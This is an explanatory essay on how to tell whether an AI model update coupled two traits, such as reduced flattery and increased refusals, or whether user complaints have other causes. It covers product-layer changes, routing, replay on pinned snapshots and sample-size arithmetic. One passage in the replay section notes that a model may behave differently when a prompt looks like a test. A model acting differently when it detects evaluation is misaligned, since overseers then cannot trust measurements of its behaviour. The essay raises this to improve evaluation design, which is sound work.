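# How to tell whether a model update really coupled two traits or a complaint has another cause

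## What a complaint about an updated model leaves open

Developers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep changing them after release. They train the models further, rewrite the instructions that accompany each conversation, and replace one version with another, often under the same product name. Some of the further training targets a particular trait, meaning a measurable tendency in a model's responses, such as warmth, readiness to refuse, or sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them when they are wrong). After such training, users sometimes report that another trait has changed too. The training may have changed it, but so may several other things, and most of them leave the user with the same impression.

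A week after an update meant to reduce flattery, a user might write that the assistant has turned cold and now refuses requests it used to accept. Something similar happened in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* listed reduced sycophancy among the new model's main advances. Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* reports that people used to GPT-4o, which sometimes praised even terrible ideas, found GPT-5 cold and its answers short. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's return little more than a day after announcing its withdrawal. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) sorted Reddit posts by theme and found that the same backlash included complaints about limits and censorship. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI then gave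 GPT-5 a warmer tone and said its internal tests showed no rise in flattery.

Training against flattery may also have made the model less warm and quicker to refuse, which is the obvious explanation for the complaint. But GPT-5 was a new system rather than a modified GPT-4o, and it came with software that chose among several models for each message. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that this software failed at launch. A curt answer that week may therefore have been an effect of the training, or it may have come from a weaker model than the one OpenAI had advertised.

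### The path of a request

When a user asks a chat app about a business plan, the app sends the model more than the question. It first adds a system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider that the user normally does not see, and it may include earlier messages, saved facts about the user and descriptions of tools. A new line in the system prompt asking for fewer compliments would make the answers less warm without any training. Saved facts can also affect tone, and OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* mentions cases in which user memory made flattery worse.

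The next step is routing, in which software decides which model or server will answer. When GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI kept retraining the router on signals such as users switching models, and a smaller "mini" version took over once a user reached a usage limit. A heavy user could therefore talk to two different models in one day. Programmers who use the developer interface (API) have more control, because they can request either a pinned snapshot, a dated version that the provider promises not to change, or an alias, a name that the provider may point to a newer version.

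The weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, come next. Training changes the weights, so any trait coupling must be in them. But answers can change even when the weights don't. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares repeated runs of one model on 25,282 benchmark questions. A plain rerun flipped the result on 1.3% of them, and moving to another type of graphics processor flipped 2.7%. Compressing the weights to four bits each, which saves memory, flipped about 12.6%, with 1,816 flips in one direction and 1,378 in the other. A provider could therefore compress a model to save money, without renaming or retraining it, and still change a noticeable share of its answers.

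A model's weights produce probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one), and the server draws at random from them. Sampling settings such as temperature control how readily it picks less likely tokens. A separate setting, reasoning effort, controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic changed the default effort in its coding tool without changing the weights, and Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) connects that change with a wave of complaints. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can also get two different answers. Grush's *I used to love Claude* (2026), a technology journalist's account of increasing pushback from the assistant, describes a story idea about aliens and religion that Claude refused outright. When Grush put the same prompts to the same model in a new conversation, it went along without comment.

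In the last step, the app displays the answer or a filter blocks it. The AI Downside's *'Responsible AI at Work'* (2026), a round-up of posts from the forum Hacker News, describes a user whom Claude blocked over a book of poetry that had entered the US public domain in January. Another commenter blamed an outdated copyright filter. An anonymous comment is weak evidence about Anthropic's systems, but this kind of filtering is common, and a user who sees a refusal can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it.

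The product layer is everything on this path except the weights and the machines that run them. It can differ between surfaces, which are the places where a company offers the model, such as the chat app, a coding tool, the API, or another firm's cloud.

### What the claim of coupling amounts to

Trait coupling is a counterfactual claim. Saying that a fix for flattery (trait A) coupled with refusal (trait B) means that refusal would not have changed as it did if the developer had left flattery alone. The relevant comparison is therefore between the updated model and an unreleased model that received the same update without the training on A.

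It helps to write this out. Let B(M) be the share of a fixed set of harmless prompts that model M refuses, and take four models:

- M₀, the model before the update;
- M_N, a copy of M₀ after an equal amount of training on data aimed at no particular trait (a neutral training control);
- M₋A, a copy of M₀ after the real update, with neutral data in place of the anti-flattery data;
- M₁, the model after the full update.

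The total change then splits into parts:

B(M₁) − B(M₀) = [B(M₁) − B(M₋A)] + [B(M₋A) − B(M_N)] + [B(M_N) − B(M₀)]

The first bracket is coupling. The second is the effect of whatever else the update trained, including any deliberate training on refusals. The third is drift, the change that further training causes regardless of which trait it targets. Suppose the refusal rates are 4% for M₀, 5% for M_N, 7% for M₋A and 9% for M₁. Refusals then rise by five points, with two from coupling, two from the rest of the update and one from drift. If a new system prompt adds another two points in the app, users see refusals rise from 4% to 11%, and coupling accounts for two of those seven points. Removing the refusal data first can change the split, because two kinds of training may reinforce each other.

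If coupling is common and strong, training away one fault will also shift other traits, so a developer will need to check those traits after each correction. If most complaints about updated models have other causes, correcting one trait at a time is more feasible than it appears from the complaints, and restoring an old system prompt may be enough to fix the problem.

Users can't isolate the first bracket from anything they see in the app. A complaint after an update shows at most that the total changed, and often not even that, because releases prompt complaints of every sort. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, counted 4,898 posts on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum in the week after GPT-5's release, about 700 a day against a three-year average of 125. They gave 1,332 of these posts at least one of three complaint labels: hatred of or frustration with a version,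 anger at the loss of GPT-4o, and missing conversations. The last two don't describe traits of the new model. The people complaining also weren't a representative sample of users. At least 30.5% of the complaints involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT, which makes up only about 2% of its use.

### The rival explanations

Besides coupling, five other causes could explain the complaint. One is that the developer may have trained refusals directly in the same update. A team that reduces flattery can also add examples of declining dangerous requests in the same training run, and if the announcement mentions only the flattery, users will connect the refusals with that change. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for excessive flattery combined several changes, and OpenAI blamed their joint effect.

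Drift also comes from changes to the weights, but it has no special link to flattery. If refusals rise just as much after training on something unrelated, such as spreadsheet formulas, then the anti-flattery data had no particular effect on them. Drift was small in the invented example, but it need not be in general.

The product layer may have changed while the weights stayed the same, or both may have changed on the same day. This complicates developers' denials as well as users' complaints. When people said in April 2024 that Claude 3 had declined since launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered that the model file never changes once loaded, that every server ran the same software and that the temperature was the same, in a reply recorded by the developer Simon Willison (2024). If accurate, the reply rules out new training, but he did not mention the system prompt. After similar complaints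 about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic denied any change to the model or to the pipeline that serves it, and it now publishes its system prompts, according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*.

A misrouted request may have reached a different model, or a faulty server or heavier compression may have made the right model run badly. These faults tend to affect only some answers. In the thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers. Another user asked whether the programmer was using the alias that follows ChatGPT, which would have explained it. The programmer wasn't, and allowed that it might be a one-off, but the cause couldn't be established from outside OpenAI.

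That leaves the users, who may have changed while the model did not.

### When the users have changed

In July 2023, as complaints about GPT-4 spread, OpenAI's vice-president Peter Welinder denied that the company had made the model "dumber" and offered a hypothesis: "When you use it more heavily, you start noticing issues you didn't see before." The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"* reports that he also asked for examples of decline and judged one to be a bug. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off than that GPT-4 had got worse, but he also complained that OpenAI changed its models without documentation.

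For three years the idea had plausibility and little data. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, supplied some. They used the records of Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They kept only the 1,260,967 votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions do not change. Their model of a vote is simple. The visitor perceives the two answers as having quality q_a and q_b, holds a threshold r for what is acceptable, and rejects both when

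max(q_a, q_b) < r.

Even if the models stay the same, rejections can rise because r rises, because closer scrutiny lowers the perceived q, or because something outside the models, such as harder prompts, makes the answers worse.

Visitors rejected the same pair of models more often over time, with the share rising by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet in 2024, visitors who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end of the year as at the start. Harder prompts do not seem to explain the rise, which was still 1.57 points a month with controls for the prompt and conversation, and 1.30 on easy English prompts. Seventeen of eighteen frequently judged models would have seemed to be in decline if looked at individually, though none of them had changed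 version.

This is good evidence that people can come to judge an unchanged model more harshly, but weaker evidence for Welinder's particular mechanism. The same voter (strictly, the same network address) grew harsher by 1.90 points a month. Adjusting for the number of votes already cast reduced that only to 1.50, so practice on the site accounts for about a fifth of the trend. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think a standard that rises with the whole field explains this better than growing familiarity with one product. But Arena has no record of how much anyone used ChatGPT at home, and we can't tell from a vote whether the voter had a higher threshold or was looking more closely, as Welinder described.

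Rising standards do not explain the opening complaint well, because it is both sudden and specific. The trend on Arena is about 0.4 points a week, and voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher on the next pair. Higher standards would also make answers seem inadequate, not cold in particular. But people could start looking for coldness within hours of a company announcing that it has trained its assistant to flatter less. Arena's votes cannot test for this, because voters did not know which model they were judging.

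The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues the other side. It distinguishes capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a given prompt. Further training can change behaviour a great deal while capability stays the same. Frequent users have built prompts and routines around the old behaviour, and these break when it changes. On this account, heavy users complain first because they are well placed to notice a real change. Both mechanisms may operate at once, so knowing that a complaint came from a heavy user does not establish its cause.

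What people ask also changes. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared English prompts that users sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. On a similarity measure where scores near 0 mean a large shift, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different regions 0.05. Seegmiller and Preum also found that small models trained on older prompts did worse on later ones, though this may not hold for the largest assistants. If people ask an assistant more medical questions or for darker fiction than they did a year ago, they will get more refusals even if the model hasn't changed.

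Users' expectations change along with their tasks. Dai and colleagues found that the share of Reddit posts asking for help with ChatGPT that were about something not working as expected rose from 17% in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025, while questions about how to use it fell.

Users disagree about the direction of the change. In the small reader poll that accompanied Grush's article, 36% of the 168 votes were for Claude having become too preachy and pushing back too hard, and 39% were for having no problems. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* begins with users who find ChatGPT as flattering as ever, but the reporter's five tests did not support that view.

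### What each explanation predicts

Four observations help to distinguish the possible causes. Two of them use replay, which means sending the same recorded prompts to two versions or configurations and comparing the answers. The table assumes that the complaint is about refusals after a fix for flattery, and that the investigator repeats each prompt often enough to average out random variation in the answers.

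| Explanation | Replay on old and new pinned snapshots | Replay with the product layer held fixed | Movement of unrelated traits | Persistence across surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait coupling | Refusals differ | Difference remains | Refusals move more than unrelated traits, and more than under neutral training | Wherever the new weights run |
| Direct training on refusals | Refusals differ | Difference remains | Refusals move; unrelated traits may stay still | Wherever the new weights run |
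| Drift | Refusals differ | Difference remains | Many traits move, under neutral training too | Wherever the new weights run |
| Product-layer change | No difference | Difference disappears | Depends on what changed: a tone instruction moves tone, lower effort affects many tasks | Only where the changed layer applies |
| Different model or serving fault | No difference, if both snapshots run properly | A different model still differs; a fault comes and goes | Often many at once, including accuracy and speed | Only on the affected routes or servers |
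| Change in users | No difference | No difference | None in replay; ratings of unchanged models fall too | Complaints can arise on any surface, even one still running the old version |

These tendencies have exceptions. A system prompt can interact with new weights so that a change in refusals appears in the app but not when the same conversation is replayed through the API without the system prompt. A single update can also match several rows at once.

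The first three rows differ in only one column. Replay and comparison across surfaces can show that the weights changed and that refusals changed with them, and an outsider can often show this if the provider still offers the old snapshot. A neutral training control is needed to distinguish drift from coupling and direct training. To tell those two apart, an investigator needs the developer's record of what went into the update or, better, the model M₋A, which only the developer can build for a commercial system.

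## Replaying fixed prompts on pinned snapshots

A replay rules out changes in what users ask or expect, but it needs a more precise claim than users usually make. "The assistant has turned cold and keeps refusing" contains two claims, one about warmth and one about refusals, and the investigator tests them separately. The investigator might restate the second as "Since the update of 12 May, the model declines a larger share of harmless requests." The restated claim includes a trait, a direction and a date, and the investigator uses the date to choose which two versions to compare.

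Naming the trait beforehand also matters, because an investigator who tests five unrelated traits, each at the usual 5% level, has a 23% chance of finding at least one "change" between two identical models. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, tightens the threshold to account for every comparison, including those the user might otherwise leave out of the report.

### Collecting the prompts

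The best prompts are real ones, each with the whole conversation up to the disputed answer, but complaints alone are a biased source. Suppose the old and new versions both refuse each of 1,000 borderline requests 10% of the time. After the update, about 100 users get a refusal and post their prompts on forums. If the investigator sends those 100 prompts to the old version, it refuses about ten, so refusals seem to have risen tenfold even though the refusal rate is the same. The investigator should therefore ignore the recorded answers and draw new ones from both versions.

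Some bias remains even then, because users complain about prompts on which the new version does worse, not those on which it does better. Prompts recorded before the update, and chosen without regard to how the model answered, avoid this bias but may miss what people ask for now. It makes sense to use both sets and score them separately. A rise in refusals that appears in both is much better evidence than one that appears only among the complaints.

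For an assistant that uses tools, the record must include what the tools returned. If the tools were run again, they might return different results, and a change in the assistant's behavior could come from those results instead of the model update. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay, in which a new model works through real past investigations using the recorded tool outputs.

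Once the prompt set is complete, the investigator freezes it. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing successive versions of text classifiers, stores its test set with a hash, a short code computed from the file. Any edit to the file changes the hash, so nobody can drop awkward prompts unnoticed after seeing the answers.

### Fixing the scoring rule and the judge

Investigators also have to write the scoring rule before they collect the answers. For refusals, they must decide whether a partial answer, a warning followed by help, or a question back to the user counts as one. A person can score a few hundred answers by hand. For thousands, investigators often use another language model as the judge, which adds errors of its own. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) had four models score the same 400 messages three times at each of several temperatures. The scores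 varied between repeats, and GPT-4's varied about as much at low temperatures as at high ones.

The judge therefore needs the same care as the model under test: a pinned version, one fixed instruction, and the answers from both versions in a single shuffled batch without labels. Scoring a sample by hand shows how often the judge is wrong. Suppose it misses 10% of refusals and wrongly flags 2% of helpful answers. A true rise from 8% to 12% is then measured as a rise from 9.0% to 12.6%, which takes about 1,220 answers per version to detect instead of 880 (the calculation is below). Random errors like these make a real change harder to detect, but a judge that treats the two versions differently can also produce a false one. This could happen if one version refuses with a curt "Sorry, I can't help with that", the other gives a paragraph of explanation, and the judge recognises the curt refusals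 more reliably.

### What an exact model name guarantees

The investigator next requests both versions through the API by exact name. How much an exact name guarantees depends on the provider. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed version, whose weights and configuration the company does not update. IDs from before the Claude 4.6 generation include a date, and a shorter name such as claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version. IDs from 4.6 onwards have no date, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned snapshot even though it looks like an alias. The guarantee doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. If a model's behavior changes under the same ID, Anthropic considers an update to this infrastructure the most likely cause.

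OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version of the model so that its behaviour stays consistent, and the only snapshot it lists is the undated gpt-6-astra. Behaviour can change even under a fixed name. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

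The model that ordinary ChatGPT users talk to is harder to pin because its API name, chat-latest, is an alias, and OpenAI's *Chat Latest* lists no dated version. OpenAI updated the model behind the alias on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. In a forum post titled *Feature Request*, a researcher had asked for a dated snapshot of an earlier alias, gpt-5-chat-latest, so that the model used for published results would remain available.

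Google promises less about its stable Gemini models, saying that they "usually don't change". It gives two weeks' notice by email before it changes which model a "latest" alias points to.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared nine providers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin, and only two published a central list of the snapshots their aliases pointed to. DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat for several versions since May 2024. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one in the published safety evaluations. Outsiders therefore have to take the name partly on trust, though statistical tests on the model's output, such as those in *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), can sometimes reveal a substitution. Six of the nine providers also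 had terms that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage independent tests, so outsiders should read the contract before testing.

Investigators can replay prompts on a snapshot only until it is retired. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for chat variants, but previews may be retired with two weeks' notice. OpenAI withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026 and gpt-5-chat-latest in July, so outsiders can no longer use either alias to replay prompts from the GPT-5 complaints of August 2025. It plans to retire the dated snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026. An investigator who expects a dispute should therefore query the old version many times while it is still available and save every answer. Those answers can later be compared with the new version's, but only for prompts that were sent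 before the old version was retired.

### Why one rerun proves little

If the old and new versions each refuse a request 20% of the time, the old one will answer and the new one will refuse in 16% of single comparisons (0.8 × 0.2). The reverse will happen just as often. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small trial of several Claude versions, reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper interprets this as a sign of a silent change in infrastructure. Ordinary randomness would explain the result equally well, and a single rerun can't distinguish between the two explanations.

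A few reruns are not much better. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, simulated a comparison with one prompt, one model and five runs under each of two conditions. The test detected even a large true effect less than a quarter of the time.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the likeliest token, reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. According to the explanation that Willison (2025) quotes, this happens because a server groups incoming requests into batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size affects how the chip splits up its arithmetic, and so how it rounds. A tiny difference in rounding can reverse the order of two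 nearly tied tokens, and after that the answers diverge. When Thinking Machines used software whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but an investigator can't install that software on a provider's servers.

These differences matter most for reasoning models, because an early divergence can grow over a long chain of thought. *M-GATE* (2026) notes from earlier studies that accuracy can vary by a few points between repeated runs at the same settings. Many reasoning models also no longer accept a temperature of zero. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many providers' models, warns that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any value except the default.

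*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature unless low temperature is what is being studied. Lowering it can hide or exaggerate a change in refusals. Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses a prompt, and the update raises the chance of refusal from 30% to 45%. At temperature zero, both versions always answer, so the change is invisible. If the chance instead rises from 45% to 55%, the refusal rate at temperature zero jumps from 0% to 100%. Users got their answers at the normal temperature, so that is the one to test.

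It is better to measure the noise by running each snapshot twice and comparing the answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with an opinion survey. Two runs of GPT-3.5's March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of its June version disagreed on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed. Without the repeat runs, nobody could tell how much of that 27% was chance.

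The self-comparison should cover several days, because load and infrastructure vary, and the investigator should alternate between the versions instead of running one on Monday and the other on Friday. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) used a longer baseline, putting the same questions to several chatbots twice a day for a month. Halfway through, Mistral moved the study's account to a new version of its app, and all eight quantities the study tracked for Mistral changed. For five of them, every daily value after the move fell outside the range of values before it. This product change may have had nothing to do with training, but the daily runs showed when it happened and ruled out chance.

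### How many prompts a replay needs

Suppose the old version refuses 8% of harmless requests and the investigator wants to be able to detect a rise to 12%. Two conventions fix how sure the test should be. At the 5% level, it raises a false alarm in one comparison in twenty when the versions are the same. With 80% power, it detects a true rise of this size four times in five. The number of independent answers needed from each version is then

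n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.04² ≈ 880.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket adds the variances of the two refusal rates, and the denominator is the squared difference between the rates. Because the difference is squared, small changes take many more answers to detect. Detecting a rise from 8% to 10% takes about 3,200 answers per version.

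An investigator could get 880 answers by asking 88 prompts ten times each, but those answers wouldn't be independent. If the model has already refused a request to describe a poison nine times, a tenth refusal adds little information. Suppose differences between prompts account for half the variance in refusals, because the model nearly always refuses some prompts and almost never refuses most. The 880 answers then estimate the refusal rate only as precisely as 880 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 160 independent answers would. Under this assumption, a prompt can never count for more than two independent answers, however often the investigator repeats it.

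The same applies to prompts that are near copies, such as fifty paraphrases of one complaint. Miller calculated margins of error for real tests with several questions about the same passage, and found that treating the questions as independent could make the margin a third of its correct size. Both Miller and *evalci* treat related answers as a cluster, so the number of clusters limits the precision.

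A replay has an advantage that the figure of 880 ignores, which is that both versions answer the same prompts. The investigator can take each prompt, subtract the old version's refusal rate from the new one's, and average the differences. Requests that both versions find touchy no longer add noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that pairing in this way, along with averaging out the random variation in answers, can make differences several times smaller detectable. Miller's formula for the number of prompts is

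n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and K is the number of answers per prompt from each version. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variance within a prompt for each version, and ω² measures how unevenly the change falls across prompts. Only the σ terms shrink as K grows.

The σ terms come from the self-comparison. Two answers to a prompt with refusal probability x disagree with probability 2x(1 − x), twice the variance of a single answer. So if the old snapshot's two answers disagree on 7.4% of prompts, σ_A² is about 0.037, which is half the total variance at a refusal rate of 8%. The table continues this example and assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two versions' refusal probabilities across prompts.

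| Answers per prompt from each version | Prompts needed | Total answers per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 534 | 534 |
| 2 | 314 | 628 |
| 5 | 182 | 910 |
| 10 | 138 | 1,380 |

When new prompts are plentiful, adding more of them is more useful than repeating the same ones. When only 200 real conversations exist, asking each one five times is enough. With fewer than 94 prompts in this example, no amount of repetition would support conclusions about requests of this kind in general. Repetition alone can still show whether these exact prompts now get different answers, which may be all a company with one critical prompt wants to know.

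The same arithmetic applies when a replay finds no change. With 200 prompts asked once each, the test can reliably detect only rises of about 6.5 points or more, so it could easily miss a real rise of four points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes dividing the number of prompts used by the number needed. For a four-point rise, that is 200/534, or 0.37. A ratio below one means the test was too small to reliably detect the difference in question, so finding no change is no reason to think the two versions are equal.

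### The 2023 study of GPT-4

The best-known replay was in the summer of 2023, when many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, sent the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1. The first version of their paper covered four tasks: identifying prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. It reported a decline in mathematics and code. The paper spread quickly, and many readers took it as proof that their suspicions were right.

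Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, which distinguishes capability from behaviour, that all 500 numbers in the mathematics test were prime. A model would therefore score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". They tested the models on 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed prime and the June version almost always guessed composite, while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. On their account, all four versions were equally bad at the task, and further training had changed only which answer they guessed.

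The revised paper added 500 composite numbers, bringing the total to 1,000 questions. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. (A shorter workshop version, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, kept the GPT-4 result.) In June, GPT-4 got 499 of the 500 composites right but only 12 of the 500 primes, so its score depended heavily on the mix of questions. It would have scored 2.4% on primes alone and 99.8% on composites alone.

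The March result is harder to reconcile with the reply, since a model that always answers "prime" would score 50% on the balanced test. The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that the model couldn't take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30. The March GPT-4 may have classified the easy composites correctly and the hard ones as prime.

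Part of the fall came from the June version ignoring the prompts' instruction to think step by step. In March, GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters, and the instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, its answers averaged four characters, and the instruction made almost no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the terse answers but doubted that the earlier reasoning was real, because the March version listed the possible divisors without dividing by them. The 24-point gain suggests that the steps helped, at least on easy numbers.

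Either way, a model that skips the steps may still be able to carry them out, and replaying one fixed prompt can't rule that out.

The code result depended on formatting. The test used 50 easy programming problems and counted an answer as a success if a website's automatic checker accepted it exactly as written. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put its code between triple quotation marks, which chat windows use to format code, and the checker rejected answers that included them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first paper never tested whether the code itself was correct. The revised paper did so by removing the extra text, and GPT-4's rate then rose from 52% to 70% instead of falling. With 50 problems, that rise is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce, but it isn't evidence of a decline.

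The revised paper has a similar weakness in a new test of whether GPT-4 followed instructions. The test asked for a yes or no answer inside square brackets, and GPT-4's compliance score fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but failed because it capitalised the first letter. "Stopped following instructions" describes this change poorly, though it would break a program that expects lower case.

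The refusal results are closer to the complaint about the flattery fix. Chen, Zaharia and Zou hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 100 sensitive questions and found that it answered 21% of the questions directly in March and 5% in June. It was supposed to decline these questions, so the drop may well have been an improvement. The survey of 1,506 opinion questions is a better guide to excessive caution, and GPT-4's response rate on it fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. When asked whether the United States would become less important in the world, for example, the June version declined to answer, stating that it had no personal opinions.

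These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's main point that the study showed large changes in behaviour but did not show that GPT-4 had lost capabilities. The same pattern occurs in newer models. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all left out the tests when given Rust code, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28, though all four could write correct Rust. Among the smaller Haiku models, version 3 kept all the tests of a similar kind in Python, version 3.5 removed them all, and version 4.5 kept them again.

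### What a difference between snapshots leaves open

A replay measures the combined effect of every change the developer made between two snapshots. OpenAI may have changed how it trained GPT-4 on safety, formatting and length between March and June 2023, and the replay can't show which of these changes made the model stop answering step by step.

The prompts may also fail to test what the user complained about. Questions about prime numbers are convenient because the answers are easy to check, but a user who finds an assistant cold has usually noticed it in a long conversation about something personal. A set of short, invented questions could show no change in warmth even if the user is right, or show a change that no user would ever encounter.

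A model may also act differently when a prompt looks like a test. Hundreds of identically worded questions with no context don't resemble ordinary use, and if the new version is better than the old one at recognising them as tests, the replay may measure that ability instead of the trait. Recorded conversations reduce this risk, which is another reason to prefer them. An investigator can also check whether the difference between versions is the same size on real and invented prompts.

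Suppose the replay passes these checks, with both snapshots running properly under the same instructions and settings, and refusals on real prompts rise from 8% to 12%. Then the users who complained were right that the new version refuses more, and higher expectations can't explain the difference. But the replay can't show whether coupling, direct training on refusals, or drift caused the increase.

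## Checking which model answered

A replay on pinned snapshots tests the intended models only if each name leads to the right model, which isn't always so. A request may instead reach a different model, a compressed copy of the intended one, or a server that runs the right model badly. A user may then accurately report cold answers or refusals but wrongly blame the update.

Providers document some of these switches, so it makes sense to look first for a label or log entry. Without one, an investigator has to infer from the answers whether a switch happened.

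### Switches that providers build in

ChatGPT's router, which switches between models, failed when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. Replaying prompts through the API on the pinned GPT-5 snapshot would not have reproduced the failure, because those requests bypass the router. The complaints could therefore still have been valid even if the replay had shown no problem.

Anthropic deliberately routes some requests for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use at launch. The two differ in their safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request at launch, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered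 instead. In the launch post, Anthropic put the share of affected sessions below 5%, promised to tell users each time, and admitted that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that after a switch, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including saved memory, files and search results. Someone could therefore upload a toxicology paper, ask only about its statistics, and spend the next hour talking to Opus. If they then complain that Fable has turned cold, their complaint is actually about Opus. The app labels the answer with the model that wrote it, so a screenshot may be enough to show which model answered.

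By default, the API returns a stop reason and no answer instead of switching models. An investigator who replays prompts through the API and counts these responses as refusals by the model will overstate the change. Suppose the classifiers stop 3% of the harmless prompts and the model itself refuses 8% of the rest, as its predecessor did. The measured refusal rate is then 10.8%, though the model is no more cautious than before. The coding tool Claude Code does switch models, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the tool recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer text, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which answers were Fable's.

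For its first days, Fable also had a safeguard that gave users no notice. When a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, Fable still answered, but Anthropic limited how well it could do so. The methods included altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and adding a small set of trained weights. A researcher would have received worse answers from a correctly named model, with no way of telling why. After what Willison describes as a huge outcry, Anthropic apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made these requests fall back visibly to Opus as well. It warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

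### Comparing two samples of answers

Outside companies that host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may compress them to save money or watermark their output with a statistical pattern in word choice so they can recognise it later. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gave users a way to detect such changes from the answers alone, and later methods build on it.

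The null hypothesis is that two sources, such as a provider's API and the original weights, give the same distribution of answers to a chosen set of prompts. The investigator takes 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from both sources, at the same settings. The next step is to take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same character. Let s_PP be the average count for two answers from the reference, s_QQ for two from the API, and s_PQ for one of each. The test statistic is

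D = s_PP + s_QQ − 2·s_PQ.

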